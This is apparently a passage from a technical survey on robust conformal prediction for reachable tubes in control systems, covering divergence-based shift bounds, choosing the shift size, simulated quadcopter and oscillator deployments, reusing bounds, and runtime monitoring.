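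The experiments do not show how well neural surrogates perform under such shifts, because Huang and colleagues tested shifts only on the linear plant. Their nonlinear plant had no inputs, and its test runs came from the calibration distribution. Their nonlinear surrogate is a set of local models fitted to the states that the training runs reached at each step, so its errors would probably grow if a controller took the plant to other states.

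### Robust conformal prediction

Another approach is to assume a limit on the total change in distribution, without saying what causes it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed this method in *Robust Validation* (2020), and Hashemi and colleagues applied it to reachable tubes in 2024. The method uses an f-divergence to measure the change. Let P be the distribution of scores during calibration and Q the distribution in operation. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(Q/P) under P, where Q/P is the ratio of the two probability densities. The engineer chooses f and a limit τ, and the radius has to work for every Q whose divergence from P is at most τ.

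Suppose a radius covers a share β of the calibration distribution. The lowest coverage it can have under any permitted Q is the smallest z with

β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ τ.

Only the total probabilities inside and outside the radius matter here. To move a given amount of probability across the boundary with the smallest change, as measured by f, multiply the probabilities of all scores inside the radius by one factor and those of all scores outside it by another. The engineer finds the β at which the lowest coverage equals 1 − α, then uses the β-quantile of the calibration scores as the radius.

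With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the divergence is the total variation distance from the previous section. The lowest coverage is then β − τ, so the engineer has to calibrate at 1 − α + τ. For 95% coverage and τ = 0.02, that is the 97% quantile. If the starts in the running example move from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.404, 0.604], the total variation is exactly 0.02, and the radius rises from 0.140 to 0.142. The exact 95% radius for the new starts is also 0.142, so the worst case can occur.

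Once τ reaches α, the calibration data cannot provide any finite radius, because a shift of that size could give a share α of the runs arbitrarily large errors. Moving the starts to [0.41, 0.61] gives τ = 0.05. A radius of 0.146 would be enough for this shift, but another shift of the same size could give 5% of the runs an error of 10, and the method has to allow for both.

A shift also increases the number of calibration runs needed. For α = 0.05 and τ = 0.04, the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + τ)⌉ requires at least 99 runs, compared with 19 without a shift. The formula in the 2025 paper by Hashemi and colleagues includes an extra factor of 1 + 1/n, which raises the minimum to 199. This factor corrects for the finite sample a second time, which is harmless but unnecessary for total variation.

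Some other divergences always give a quantile below 100%. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 give the 99.1% quantile. The quantile stays below 100% because this divergence is infinite if Q contains errors that P never produces, so assuming it is at most τ already rules out a new kind of failure. Cauchois and colleagues state their theory for divergences of this type. Total variation is outside that class, although the bound β − τ follows directly from its definition. Total variation is the safer choice for hardware that might fail in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

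### Choosing the size of the shift

Hashemi and colleagues write that τ is usually not known beforehand but can be estimated from data, and in their experiments they estimated it from 300,000 trajectories. An engineer with even 59 independent runs of the deployed system could calibrate on those directly and would not need τ. Robust conformal prediction is therefore mainly useful before any such runs exist, when τ has to come from something other than deployment data.

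Data can show that a shift is large but rarely that it is small. If 12% of deployed runs exceed a threshold that 5% of calibration runs exceed, and both shares are accurate, the total variation between the two distributions is at least 0.07. An upper limit on the total variation has to hold for every possible event, including rare ones missing from the data. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates a change in the inputs to a prediction, which can often be estimated, from a change in the outcome for a given input, which cannot be identified from the data in the paper's setting. For a tube, an engineer can measure where deployed runs will start but cannot tell from the starting states alone how the hardware will respond.

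A reasonable procedure is to vary masses, friction and noise in the simulator over ranges the engineer can defend, compute the total variation between the resulting score distributions, and take the largest value. The quality of the result is limited by how well the ranges are chosen. Cauchois and colleagues also propose ways to estimate plausible shifts, which they describe as well motivated but heuristic.

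It matters whether τ limits the total variation between trajectories or between scores. Scores are computed from trajectories, so their distributions cannot differ more between two environments than the trajectory distributions do, and a limit for trajectories also holds for scores. However, that limit can be too large to be useful. In a quadcopter test by Hashemi and colleagues, 12 noise values enter at each of 100 steps, and deployment multiplies their variance by 1.8. With 1,200 noise values in each run, a single trajectory is almost always enough to identify the environment that produced it, so the total variation between trajectories is close to 1. Between scores, it was about 0.14. Similarly, a slightly different controller on a noise-free plant changes almost every trajectory a little, which can make the total variation between trajectories 1 even if no error grows by much.

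*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a distance that handles such small changes better. The distance allows every score to move by a limited amount and a limited share of scores to move anywhere. The radius is then a higher quantile plus a margin, like the 0.026 in the controller example above. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes this distance and f-divergences as alternatives for safe planning. Choosing the limits remains difficult with the Lévy–Prokhorov approach. In one of the 2025 paper's image-classification tests, it was also unclear how to choose the radius for the competing f-divergence method, and coverage was highly sensitive to that choice.

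### Simulated deployments

Hashemi and colleagues tested their method by calibrating in one simulator and deploying in another with more noise. The table compares the robust radius with an ordinary conformal radius for the same target. The last two columns give the percentage of 300,000 deployed runs whose scores were within the radius:

| System | Noise variance multiplied by | Allowed τ | Estimated shift | Target | Robust | Ordinary |
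|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.58 | 70.86 |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.50 | 49.64 |
| Unstable oscillator | 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.87 | 55.73 |

The ordinary radius fell short of its coverage target in every test, while the robust radius exceeded it. For the oscillator, the ordinary tube contained only 56.52% of 10,000 deployed runs, and the robust tube contained 95.91%. For the quadcopter, both tubes contained all 10,000 runs in both tests, because other sources of slack made up for the ordinary radius being too small.

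A moderate shift can substantially lower the guarantee. At τ = 0.225, the oscillator's radius had to be calibrated at 99.5% to get a robust guarantee of 77%, and no radius from these data could have guaranteed 95%. The powertrain example in the 2025 paper keeps a 95% target, but its noise covariance rises by only 20% and τ is 0.04. All of these deployments are simulators with the same equations and stronger noise. Real hardware can also have delays, wear and contact forces that the simulator lacks, so the experiments are better evidence that the calculation works than that anyone can choose τ for a real machine.

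### Reusing a bound for new reference trajectories

A robot that follows many plans needs a new tube for each one, and recording new calibration runs every time would take too long. Nath and colleagues instead use the pooled radius described earlier, which they calibrate once on random references from a planner. For each new reference, they recompute only the surrogate's reachable set and inflate it by the stored radius.

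The radius can be reused for a new reference only if that reference is an independent draw from the same planner, the starting error follows the same distribution as before, and the surrogate and the method of computing the feedback stay the same. Nath and colleagues describe the radius as reusable across controllers because each reference gives a different closed loop, but this does not extend to a retuned feedback law or a new planner. A warehouse robot would also violate these conditions if its planner started producing sharper turns after someone rearranged the shelves, even though its software had not changed.

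Reuse widens the reachable sets much more for some systems than for others. If the reported log-volumes are natural logarithms, the pooled sets were about 1.3 times as wide in a typical direction for a simulated hopping robot, 1.4 times for the swimmer, 2.6 times for a unicycle and 15 times for a planar quadcopter. With 100 calibration runs and a 99% target, the run with the largest error determines the radius, so a single badly tracked reference may explain much of the increase. Calibrating slow and fast manoeuvres separately could help, if the engineer defines the groups before looking at the calibration errors.

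### Recalibrating and monitoring

The safest order is to freeze the surrogate, controller and planner, then record calibration runs, and then compute the tube. Any later change to the surrogate, controller or planner requires new runs, even if the change was made because the tube failed a safety check. For hardware, the engineer can train the surrogate and choose the scales of the trajectory score in simulation, where data are easy to collect, and reserve the hardware runs for the final quantile. Then 59 independent runs are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, and τ does not have to be estimated.

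A separate test set should stay unused until the tube is finished, and any redesign after a test needs a new set. With up to five rounds of testing, allowing each a 1% chance of a false pass keeps the total chance at or below 5%. Showing 95% coverage in a round then takes 90 runs without a violation, compared with 59 for a single test allowed the full 5%.

In operation, the engineer can score every completed run and count the scores above the calibrated threshold. If the true rate is 5%, only 1.2% of 50-run batches have seven or more such scores, so seven is a sensible alarm level. If the rate rises to 20%, about 90% of batches trigger the alarm. At 10%, only 23% do, so small shifts take several batches to detect. Counting scores gives a much earlier warning than waiting for runs to leave the tube. In the second quadcopter test above, about half the scores exceeded the ordinary radius while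 every run was still inside the tube.

The engineer can also monitor the error during a run by starting the surrogate from the same initial state and comparing its prediction with the measured state at each step. If the error exceeds the calibrated radius, the tube's proof no longer applies to the rest of that run, and the system can switch to a backup controller. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts during the run whether a safety requirement will hold, using robust conformal prediction to allow for a bounded shift. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as new data arrive. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that it can follow arbitrary shifts but generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system, so adjusting the threshold does not replace recalibration.
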